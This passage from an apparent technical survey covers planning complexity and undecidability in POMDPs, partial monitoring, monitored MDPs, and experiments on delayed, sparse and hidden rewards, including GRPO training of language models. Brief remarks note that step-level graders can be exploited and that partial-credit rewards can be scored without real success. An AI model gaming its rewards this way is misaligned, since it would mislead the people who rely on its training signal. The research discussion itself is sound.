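To widen this gap, the environment runs m² rounds and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent succeeds in all of them. The best return is still 1 for a satisfiable formula, but for an unsatisfiable formula with 100 clauses it is at most 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even a very rough estimate of the best return would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable.

The earlier encoding of SAT, in which the agent sees the values chosen so far, needs a separate state for every partial assignment, or about 10³⁰ states for 100 variables. With a hidden clause, one round needs a state only for each combination of a clause, a position in the list of variables and whether the clause is true yet. That is about 20,000 states for 100 variables and 100 clauses.

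A POMDP with observations can encode harder problems. The environment can set every other variable at random and show the agent the result, so each of the agent's choices may depend on all the random values so far. Lusena and colleagues use a problem of this kind to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best return to within a constant factor unless P = PSPACE. For policies that depend only on the latest observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can even find one that is at least as good as the average unless P = NP. They stress that these results rule out guarantees, and that fast algorithms may still find good policies for many POMDPs.

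Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that, most likely, no agent can carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts, even after an arbitrary amount of computation beforehand.

### A Turing machine inside a coin-tossing environment

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, when the number of steps is unlimited, no program can decide for every POMDP whether some policy's expected return exceeds a given level. Their proof builds on a theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random as they read a sequence of symbols. Such an automaton becomes an environment without observations if each symbol is an action and reaching an accepting state earns a reward of 1.

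Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, sets out a proof of the theorem that Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989. It turns the question of whether a Turing machine halts into a question about the best return:

1. Replace the Turing machine with a two-counter machine, which has a finite set of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it tests whether each counter is zero, changes the counters by at most 1 and moves to a new state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation, so no program can decide whether they all halt.
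2. Require the agent to write out a complete run of the machine. For each step, it writes the counters as a row of zeros and a row of ones, followed by the machine's state.
3. Let the environment check the format, the starting values, the changes of state and that the run ends in the halting state. All this needs only finite memory.
4. Compare the successive values of each counter by tossing coins, because a finite environment cannot count rows of unlimited length.
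5. Combine the comparisons into a verdict on the whole run, and let the agent write the run again and again until there are enough verdicts.

The coin tosses in step 4 test whether two rows, of i and j symbols, are equally long. The environment keeps track of i − j modulo 12, and if this isn't zero, the lengths are different. Otherwise, it relies on four coins. It tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in one row, an orange coin twice for each symbol in the other, and a blue and a green coin once for every symbol in either row. A coin is "lucky" if all its tosses land heads. If only red or orange is lucky, the result is "different". If only blue or green is lucky, the result is "same". In all other cases there is no result.

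If the rows are equally long, every coin gets the same number of tosses, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the rows have 10 and 22 symbols, the red coin gets 20 tosses and is lucky about once in a million attempts. The blue and green coins get 32 tosses each, and the chance that either is lucky is about one in two billion. "Different" is therefore about 2,000 times as likely as "same". Rote proves that the ratio is at least 2,048 whenever the lengths differ. The environment only has to store the difference in length modulo 12 and which coins are still lucky.

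A run passes if every comparison gives "same" and fails if every comparison gives "different". Nearly all runs get no verdict, because their results are mixed or missing. A correct run is as likely to pass as to fail, but a single wrong counter value makes failing at least 2,048 times as likely as passing. The environment gives a reward of 1 at the first pass, unless ten failures come before it. If the machine halts, an agent that keeps repeating the correct run has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times before it passes, so its expected return can exceed 0.99. If the machine never halts, every run contains a mistake, and no policy has an expected return above 0.01.

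A program that could estimate the best return to within 0.4 would therefore solve the halting problem, so even a rough approximation is uncomputable in general. In the earlier encoding of the halting task, the environment ran the program and needed unlimited memory. Here the environment is finite and its reward is easy to compute, because the agent supplies the computation and the environment only checks it.

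The environment can also be very small. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs one with seven states and at most six actions, where only the probability of starting in each state can vary. No program can decide, for every choice of those probabilities, whether some sequence of actions gives a greater than 1/7 probability of ending in one particular state.

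This proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which gives pairs of words and asks for a sequence of pairs in which the left-hand words, joined together, spell the same as the right-hand words. For example, the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), in that order, give "abb" on both sides. No program can solve every such puzzle. Seven states can't store two long words, so Rote writes the words as decimal digits inside the probabilities, and each action appends more digits. The agent's belief holds the words because it can have any number of digits. Schmidhuber's remark that RL is as hard as any problem in computer science therefore applies even to environments with seven states, provided the agent can't see which state it is in.

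Computation of this kind is extremely slow. Rote estimates that an agent has to repeat a run of m steps about 5 × 4^(m²) times in the coin-tossing environment, which for m = 5 is about 6 × 10¹⁵ repetitions. With discounting, a reward that comes so late is worth almost nothing. It remains undecidable whether some policy reaches a given discounted return exactly, but a planner can approximate the best return. As in the proof that discounted rewards are learnable, it can ignore everything after a fixed number of steps and search the remaining finite problem, which may take a very long time but is guaranteed to finish.

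### Sensors that reveal enough

The hardest environments above give the agent little or no evidence about what matters. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, ask how much easier planning becomes when every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP observable if, for some ω above 0 and any two beliefs b and b′,

difference between the observations expected under b and b′ ≥ ω × difference between b and b′.

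Both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has ω = 1/2. The condition restricts only the sensors, so any transitions between states are allowed. Golowich and colleagues consider this realistic because a designer can often add a better sensor but can't change how the world works.

Under this condition, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose two robots are in the same room, which could be either of two, and each has a sensor that identifies the room correctly 75% of the time. One robot initially gives the true room a 50% probability and the other only 10%. Each correct reading multiplies the odds of the true room by 3, and each wrong one divides them by 3. After 20 readings, 15 of them correct, both robots are more than 99.9% sure of the true room, so their starting beliefs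 hardly affect what they should do.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the effect of a wrong starting belief shrinks exponentially on average, whatever policy the agent follows. A planner can therefore use only the last L actions and observations, where L is proportional to log(SH/ε)/ω⁴ for S states, H steps and a permitted error of ε. It then solves an ordinary planning problem whose states are these short windows. With A actions and O observations there are about (OA)ᴸ windows, so the running time is quasipolynomial, with an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

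The guarantee is too weak to use directly. The rate in the proof contains a factor of 2⁴⁰, so for ten states and ω = 1/2, the bound on the belief's error falls below 0.01 only after more than 10¹⁴ steps. Beliefs can converge far sooner, as with the two robots, but the evidence for that comes from the particular environment, not the theorem.

It isn't enough for the sensor to distinguish any two *states*. Suppose a building has two wings with two rooms each, and the robot sees one of four colours:

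| Room | Colours, equally likely |
| --- | --- |
| East 1 | Red, blue |
| East 2 | Green, yellow |
| West 1 | Red, green |
| West 2 | Blue, yellow |

Every room has its own pattern. But if the robot moves at random between the two rooms of its wing, each colour appears a quarter of the time in either wing, so the robot cannot tell which wing it is in, however many readings it takes. Golowich and colleagues use a larger version of this arrangement to hide a clause of a SAT formula from an agent, even though the agent's sensor can distinguish any two states.

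### Policies with limited memory

Instead of better sensors, a designer can settle for the best policy that uses a small amount of memory. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare the difficulty of finding out whether an agent can reach a target:

| Required probability of reaching the target | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
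| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 1 | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| As close to 1 as we like | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| At least a given number below 1 | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A program can always decide this, though perhaps slowly. Over a finite number of steps, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports a smaller drop in complexity, from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete, where NP^PP is a class between NP and PSPACE.

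Asadi and colleagues give an example that separates the top two rows. An agent without observations starts in an unready state and can wait or commit. Each wait has a 1/2 chance of moving it to a ready state, where it stays until it commits. Committing reaches the target from the ready state and fails permanently from the unready one. After n waits, committing succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Each extra wait raises this probability, but it never reaches 1, so no policy is optimal. With discounting at γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for a successful commitment, the best policy is to wait three times and then commit, for an expected return of 0.64.

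An agent with no memory can't count its waits, but it can commit with a small probability q at every step. It then succeeds with probability (1 − q)/(1 + q), or 0.98 for q = 0.01. Randomness can therefore partly replace memory, but it causes a long delay. In other environments, even the best policy with too little memory may do very badly, and then it is of little use that searching for it has lower complexity.

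Lusena and colleagues describe another tractable class, which Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko studied in 1996. If only a fixed number of states can produce each observation, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to within a fixed error. Chattopadhyay and Ray show that partial observation makes the problem no harder in a modified model, where events happen at random and the controller can only block some of them.

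### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Golowich and colleagues' argument that nobody can plan in observable POMDPs in polynomial time no longer holds, because it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. The hypothesis stated that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula (a SAT formula with three variables per clause) with n variables in time 2^o(n), meaning a time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An AI system from OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm one of its AI models found. Whether P equals NP is still open.

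The results on POMDPs rest on different assumptions, so the refutation affects only some of them:

| Result | Assumption | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No polynomial-time planning over finitely many steps | P ≠ PSPACE | Unaffected |
| No polynomial-time approximation without observations | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No program for planning over unlimited steps | None | Unaffected |
| No polynomial-time planning in observable POMDPs | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Has lost its support |
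| No planning faster than a certain exponential rate if the sensor only distinguishes pairs of states | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Has lost its support, though a weaker bound remains |

In the proof for observable POMDPs, the agent again sets variables to satisfy a hidden clause, but the sensor reveals the clause with probability ω at each step. The environment repeats the trial so many times that in some trials the sensor shows only noise. With these repetitions, the environment's size grows roughly like e^(2√(ωn)) for a formula with n variables. A polynomial-time planner for a fixed ω would therefore solve 3-SAT in time exponential in √n. This used to contradict the hypothesis that 3-SAT requires time exponential in n. Ruling out such a planner now requires assuming that 3-SAT takes longer than exponential time in √n, and the existence of a 2^o(n) algorithm doesn't by itself show whether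 that assumption is true.

The kind of sensor in the example with the coloured rooms still doesn't make planning easy unless P = NP. For a formula with m clauses and n variables, the environment that Golowich and colleagues build has only 4mn states, and the best returns for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by at least 1/m. A planner that ran in time polynomial in the size of the environment and in 1/ε would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time. However, the stronger claim that planning takes nearly exponential time no longer follows.

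The quasipolynomial algorithm of Golowich and colleagues does not depend on the hypothesis, so planning in observable POMDPs can be done in quasipolynomial time, and possibly faster.

### Two workshops that look the same

Now suppose the agent sees the state but not the reward. A robot puts each finished part into one of two bins. In one workshop, a part in the left bin earns 1 and a part in the right bin earns 0. In another workshop, the rewards are reversed. The robot sees the same things in both workshops, so it behaves the same way in both. If it puts a fraction p of T parts into the left bin, it earns pT in one workshop and (1 − p)T in the other. In at least one of them, it therefore earns no more than T/2, however much it practises.

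Next, suppose the robot can give up 5 units of reward to see the reward for a single part. It can identify its workshop from one look. With 100 parts and no looks, choosing at random earns 50 on average. If the robot looks at the reward for the first part, it earns 0.5 on average for that part and 99 for the rest, minus 5 for the look, for a total of 94.5. Looking once earns more on average than never looking whenever there are more than 11 parts.

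If the work never ends and the robot discounts later rewards, a look gains 0.5γ/(1 − γ). This is 4.5 at γ = 0.9, which is less than the penalty for looking, and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. A look earns no immediate reward and is valuable only because it improves later choices.

David Krueger, Jan Leike and colleagues studied this setting in 2020 under the name *active reinforcement learning*. In Hutter's minimisation problem, the agent could learn an input's value by trying it, but here the robot learns nothing from trying the other bin unless it also gives up some reward to see the result.

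### How fast regret can grow

If rewards are random, one look is no longer enough. Suppose one bin earns 1 slightly more often than the other, so that their average rewards differ by Δ. Telling which is better takes roughly 1/Δ² readings, and the cost of those readings depends on how the robot gets them:

- If it sees the reward for every part, a reading costs it at most Δ, for using the worse bin. Learning costs about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ, while never learning costs about ΔT. The worst case for the robot is when these are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, and both are then √T.
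- If each reading costs 1, learning costs about 1/Δ². This equals ΔT when Δ = 1/T^(1/3), and both are then T^(2/3).

These rates are two of only four possible ones in *partial monitoring*, a theory of repeated games without states. In each round the agent picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Together they determine a reward and a signal, and the agent sees only the signal. Gábor Bartók, Dean Foster and colleagues proved in 2014 that in every such game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee grows at one of these rates (leaving out constants and logarithms):

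| Class | Regret after T rounds | For T = 1,000,000 | Example with the bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One bin is never worse than the other |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | The robot sees every reward |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | The robot pays for each look |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | The robot never sees a reward |

Average regret per round goes to zero in every class except the hopeless one. Charging an agent to see its rewards therefore only slows its learning, but hiding them completely can make learning impossible.

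### Monitored MDPs

In a real workshop, the robot may not always be able to observe its reward on request. It may first have to fetch a measuring device, walk to a room with a camera or wait for the supervisor to come back. Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced *monitored MDPs* for such cases in 2024. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) names partial monitoring as the inspiration for monitored MDPs.

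A monitored MDP adds a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and the agent sees the states of both the monitor and the environment. After each step, the monitor shows the agent either the true reward from the environment or a signal that no reading is available. The agent still has to maximise all its rewards, including those it doesn't see.

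*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a corridor with a button that switches monitoring on and off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but pays a penalty. The best policy is to leave monitoring off, walk to the rewarding cell at the end, and collect a reward the agent never sees. The agent first has to press the button to learn this policy, even though the policy itself never involves pressing it.

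Kazemipour and colleagues call a monitored MDP *unsolvable* if even one of its rewards is never visible, because the agent can't find out whether to seek or avoid the action that earns it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the extreme case *hopeless*. In that case the agent can't rule out any policy as optimal, for example because the environment never shows any rewards.

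For unsolvable cases, Kazemipour and colleagues look for the best policy under the cautious assumption that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value. In their example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. Under the cautious assumption, going left leads to a snake, so the best policy is to go up.

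This standard rules out disasters but can give up a large reward, since the treasure may be there. The agent also has to know the lowest possible reward. In the example with the two bins, if the robot can never look, the lowest value for both bins is 0, so all policies are equally good by this standard.

### Looking without looking for ever

Many exploration methods are optimistic and treat an action as promising until experience shows otherwise. When rewards are unseen, an optimistic agent may repeat the same action forever because it never observes a reward that would correct its estimate. A pessimistic agent instead assumes the worst about a reward that is only hard to observe, and stops trying to observe it.

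The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent pursues rewards it has never seen, with a bonus that shrinks after each failed attempt to see them. In the others, it assumes the lowest value for any reward it still hasn't seen and otherwise explores optimistically. They prove that, with high probability, the agent follows a policy within ε of the best cautious one on all but about

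SAH / (ρε³(1 − γ)⁵)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A count the joint states and actions of the environment and the monitor, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest probability, above zero, with which the monitor shows a reward. This was the first such bound for monitored MDPs, and it covers the unsolvable ones too.

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10¹³ before we multiply by S, A and H, and Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a guide to practical settings. The dependence on ρ is more informative. The bound doubles if the monitor shows rewards half as often, and Kazemipour and colleagues prove, in a simpler setting without states, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

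The agent usually doesn't know ρ, so it can't tell a reward that is very rarely shown from one that is never shown. Yang and colleagues' agent had the same difficulty with buttons that almost never work. Here the cautious standard gives the agent a sensible way to act until a reading arrives, but if the unseen reward is large, the agent forgoes it until then.

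## Experiments on delayed rewards, missing rewards and memory

Experiments can keep a task fixed and change only the reward signal or the learner. This measures how much a delayed or hidden reward hurts performance in an ordinary environment, which worst-case proofs don't show.

### Moving a reward to the step that earned it

Potential-based shaping helps only if the designer can guess which states are promising. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network instead. After each step, the network predicts the episode's total reward from the steps so far, and the agent's reward for that step is the change in the prediction. Suppose an episode has four steps and a reward of 1 at the end, and the successive predictions are 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The agent then receives 0.1, 0.7, 0 and 0.1, plus a correction of 0.1 at the end.

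This is again the change-in-score reward, with the predicted total as the score. Without discounting, every episode keeps its original total, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if the predictions are bad. Bad predictions can still slow learning by rewarding steps that did not affect the outcome.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, with 100 runs each. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. If it starts by going up and then right, it loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other start earns 50 immediately and nothing later. From the third move onwards, its actions have no effect. RUDDER learned the better start much faster than standard algorithms and potential-based shaping, and its advantage seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. This result is compatible with the proofs that delay alone adds little difficulty, because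 those proofs concern the best algorithms. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that some standard algorithms pass information about a late reward backwards so slowly that they need exponentially many updates.

The results on 52 Atari video games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard algorithm, sped up learning on 32 games and raised final scores on 29, averaged over three runs. If RUDDER made no difference, it would still score higher on 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. The improvement was largest on games with long delays, such as Bowling, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly.

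*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) used a version of an example from the RUDDER paper. The agent sees which of four brands a broken watch is and decides whether to repair it. If it does, it finds out the profit 50 steps later, after random delivery problems have added costs. Repairing gains 3.5 on average for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. The profit on a single watch has a standard deviation of about 11, so the agent needs many deliveries to learn which brands are worth repairing.

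Selvakumar's alternative to RUDDER uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions can change, then averages the profit for each brand and decision. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The task suits this method unusually well because only one decision matters and the state has just five components, but the result shows that learned reward redistribution can be slower than a simpler method even on the kind of problem that motivated it.

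### The same robots with the reward at the end

Simulated robots allow a cleaner test of delay. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, a robot normally receives a reward at every step. Researchers can instead add up these rewards and give the robot the total at the end of each episode, which leaves the episode's undiscounted return unchanged.

In *Latent Reward* (2024), Qu, Jiang and colleagues trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on both versions of four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. TD3 did poorly when the reward came only at the end. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simple remedy, which is to give every step an equal share of the total reward. This also did poorly.

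Their own method uses a language model to write a program that picks out the quantities that matter for the task. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, the program reduces 376 numbers describing the state to about six, such as the robot's height and stability. A second model then fits rewards to these quantities so that they add up to the recorded totals, much as in the least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues. The resulting agents did about as well as agents that received the original reward at every step, and sometimes better. This agrees with the theory, in which learning from totals gets easier when there are fewer unknown rewards to estimate. However, the language model supplied knowledge that an agent starting from nothing wouldn't have.

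Part of the damage from delay may come from discounting. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) moves rewards to the end in the same way on six tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward received after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.00004 of what it would if received at the start. A discounting agent would have almost no incentive to pursue it, even if it could identify exactly which actions earned it.

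Other experiments compare a reward for progress with a reward for success. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a reward of 100 at the target and −1 for every step, the agent learned more slowly than with a reward for each move in the right direction. By the end of training, the two versions performed equally well. Each version was run five times.

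In some tasks, the type of reward matters more. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) compared a new method with an older one on two robot-arm tasks that reward only success. Over eight runs, the gap between the methods shrank by a factor of 3.6 when the older one instead received a reward based on distance to the target. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) found a similar pattern on nine control tasks. Adding random noise to the rewards makes an agent explore more, and this helped much more when the agent was rewarded only for success.

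These comparisons change what the reward expresses as well as when it arrives. A robot that pushes a block to within a centimetre of its target earns nearly the full reward if the reward is based on distance, but nothing if it is based on success. Some supposedly sparse versions also reward more than success. *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) points out that simulated walking robots often still receive a reward for staying healthy, which gives them some information about their progress before they reach the goal.

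### When a language model never succeeds

A language model trained with GRPO, a common method, learns nothing from a problem if it fails every attempt. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is scored by comparing its reward with the group's average. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the successful attempt scores +0.875, which makes it more likely, and the others score −0.125. If all eight fail, every score is 0.

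If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success rate p | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

With a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt and 64 attempts per problem, only about one problem in 16 gives the model anything to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps.

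A run of failures doesn't prove that a model's chance of success is zero. A model with a 1% success rate fails 128 times in a row about 28% of the time. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed on all 128 attempts. When retested on these problems, the same model succeeded on 0.57% of attempts. Ordinary training on the hard problems alone raised this to 13.6%. In another experiment with a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, after which the model improved quickly.

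They also tried to make the model explore more by giving it a bonus for randomness, allowing larger updates after rare successes, and rewarding it for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. The bonus made its output increasingly random, but none of these methods helped it solve more problems. We would expect this from the lock without lights, where more random presses don't help because nearly every sequence is wrong.

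What did help was to show the model the beginning of a human solution. As with Hutter's hidden answer, revealing part of the solution leaves far fewer possibilities to try. Half of the model's attempts at the hard problems included such a hint and half didn't. Qu, Setlur and colleagues then measured how often it solved the same problems on a single attempt without a hint:

| Training problems | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
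| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

The hints made only a small difference when the model trained on hard problems alone, but a large one when it also trained on easy problems. Without hints, the model's progress on the easy problems hindered its progress on the hard ones. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method that gives the model partial solutions and shows less of each solution as the model improves.

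Adding easier problems to the training data can also help when a model never earns a reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a network of ten branches, each ten points long, that meet in the centre. The model had to list the points from the centre to the end of one branch. Following a random branch would succeed one time in ten, but the model never succeeded, even after training with each of four methods. When half of the training examples had five branches of five points each, the model learned the original task with the ordinary method.

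Only some of the easy examples worked. From examples with two branches of five points, the model learned to try only two branches, and from examples with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Mixing all the sizes worked, so a designer didn't have to know in advance which sizes would help.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the five-branch puzzles require the same search as the ten-branch ones, while an easy maths problem may have little in common with a hard one. Qu, Setlur and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning of a hard problem much more than a closely related easy problem did.

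### Partial credit needs new information

Two of the four methods that failed in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment were meant to reward every step. They estimate the chance of success before and after a step by having a model attempt the rest of the task several times from each point. If every attempt fails, both estimates are 0, and so is the reward for the step.

When a stronger model finished the task, about half of the steps received nonzero rewards, but the model in training still failed and often repeated the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were so different that a step useful to one wasn't useful to the other.

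Programming problems offer a better source of partial credit, because a program may pass some tests and fail others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that it couldn't have seen the solutions before. The model initially solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. They kept the puzzles and changed only the reward:

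| Reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The fraction of tests passed | Some progress for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test |
| The fraction of tests passed, then pass or fail | Under 1% success for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed expresses a different preference from rewarding complete success, like the reward per clause in the SAT example. A model can score well with programs that never pass every test. But training on this fraction can still lead to occasional complete successes, which the pass-or-fail reward could then reinforce. Each training step contained 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce about one success every 13 steps.

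### Grading the answer or the steps

Once a model sometimes succeeds, rewards for individual steps can speed up learning. Prakash and Buvanesh compared the same methods on an easier puzzle with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start. The model learned to solve it with all four methods. VinePPO, which rewards each step by the change in the estimated chance of success, needed fewer rounds of training than a method that rewarded only the answer, but each round took about five times as long because the model had to finish many partial solutions.

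This agrees with the proof by Jia and colleagues that outcome reward isn't fundamentally harder to learn from than process reward. It also shows a practical drawback that their count of episodes doesn't capture. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that a robot can't usually return to the middle of a task, so this way of estimating the value of a step is impractical outside a simulator.

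A trained grader can judge a step before the task is finished, but its judgement may be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which are reliable but infrequent, with process rewards, which are frequent but can be biased or easy to exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that rewarding individual steps can encourage needlessly long reasoning.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many process rewards, including grades from another language model and checks on intermediate values, on models of three sizes and two sets of problems. None gave the models a useful signal. A plausible reward for algebra also differed substantially from one for logic, so each new kind of problem needed its own reward.

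Selvakumar's experiment with a language model that uses software tools was more encouraging. Giving more weight to actions that changed something in the environment raised the success rate from 35% to 46%. But each version had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance. Results from different groups are also hard to combine because, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the groups use different tasks, starting models and training methods.

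### Rewards the agent has to uncover

An agent in a monitored MDP may not see its reward at all, whereas an agent given outcome reward sees the total. *Beyond Optimism* includes small test environments where an agent collects coins and avoids toxic clouds, and it varies how the agent gets to see the rewards for coins and clouds.

In the easiest version, the monitor hides each of these rewards with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore needs about twice as many visits to get the same number of readings, in line with the bound that Kazemipour and colleagues proved. It must leave the missing readings out of its averages, because recording them as 0 would make a coin worth 1 seem to be worth 0.5.

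Another version is designed to make greedy exploration fail. At each step the agent chooses a monitoring action, and it earns a small, visible reward if this action doesn't match the monitor's state. It sees what a coin is worth only if the two match. A greedy agent soon avoids matches to earn the small rewards, so it never sees a coin's value and never learns to collect one. The best policy also avoids matches, but it collects the large coin as well. As with the button in the corridor, the agent can find this policy only by taking actions that the policy itself never takes, in this case matching the monitor's state.

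Another monitor has several levels and reveals rewards only at the highest one. To reach that level, the agent must take the right sequence of actions, and it loses some reward along the way. As in the lock with lights, the agent can see its progress, but occasional random actions are unlikely to complete the sequence.

### Separating memory from other difficulties

An agent in a partially observable environment can fail because it doesn't remember what it saw, or because it can't work out which action earned a delayed reward. A low score alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

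*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects tasks that are *memory improvable*, meaning that an agent can do better by coping with partial observability and not for some other reason. Suppose two agents use the same learning algorithm and are rewarded in the same way, but only one sees the full state. If that agent does much better, the other must be doing worse because it lacks information, since the rewards are equally late for both. If the two do equally well, the task is no use for testing memory.

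POBAX, a collection of tasks by Tao and colleagues, covers several kinds of partial observability. They report that the tasks require memory that is hard to learn. An agent may do badly on them because it has too little memory or because it can't learn well what to store. The tasks can't test the undecidability results, because Rote's construction needs far too many repetitions to run.

### More computation for each action

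An agent may also fail because it computes too little before it acts, even if it can see everything. Ghugare and colleagues, who proved that some MDPs require more computing time than others, tested the effect of extra computation on 31 tasks with five runs each. Their neural network applies the same block of calculations 1, 2, 5 or 10 times before choosing an action. Repeating the block adds computation but not parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

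More repetitions generally helped, although on the box-moving puzzles performance often peaked at five, and some navigation tasks improved only slightly. Ghugare and colleagues also compared five repetitions with two ordinary networks. One of these, a deep residual network, had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. The success rates on three of the puzzles were:

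| Puzzle | Five repetitions | Deep residual network | Simple network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving boxes, easier version | 96% | 94% | 67% |
| Moving boxes, harder version | 97% | 58% | 37% |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 | 72% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Repeating the same calculation seems to suit these puzzles. The amount of computation can't fully explain the results, because the residual network used more and did worse. The type of calculation also matters, since repeating a residual block did not bring the same benefit.

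Extra computation might help an agent explore or help it learn more from the same experience. To separate these effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second agent on data that a first agent had collected. Averaged over two box-moving tasks, the second agent succeeded 38% of the time when both agents used one repetition, 81% when only the second used five, and 97% when both used five. On tasks longer than those in training, the success rates were 3%, 44% and 43%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning more from the data rather than from better exploration.

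### Why the worst case can be a poor guide

A model's initial success rate is a much better guide to how long learning will take than the number of sequences it could produce. A solution to a maths problem might contain 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of this length. If only one were right and all were equally likely, training would never find it. But the model that Qu, Setlur and colleagues started with solved their hard problems about once in 175 attempts, because many sequences lead to the right answer and the model's earlier training had made sensible ones far more likely than the rest. Hutter's argument allows for this, because the difficulty depends on what remains unknown after everything the agent has observed.

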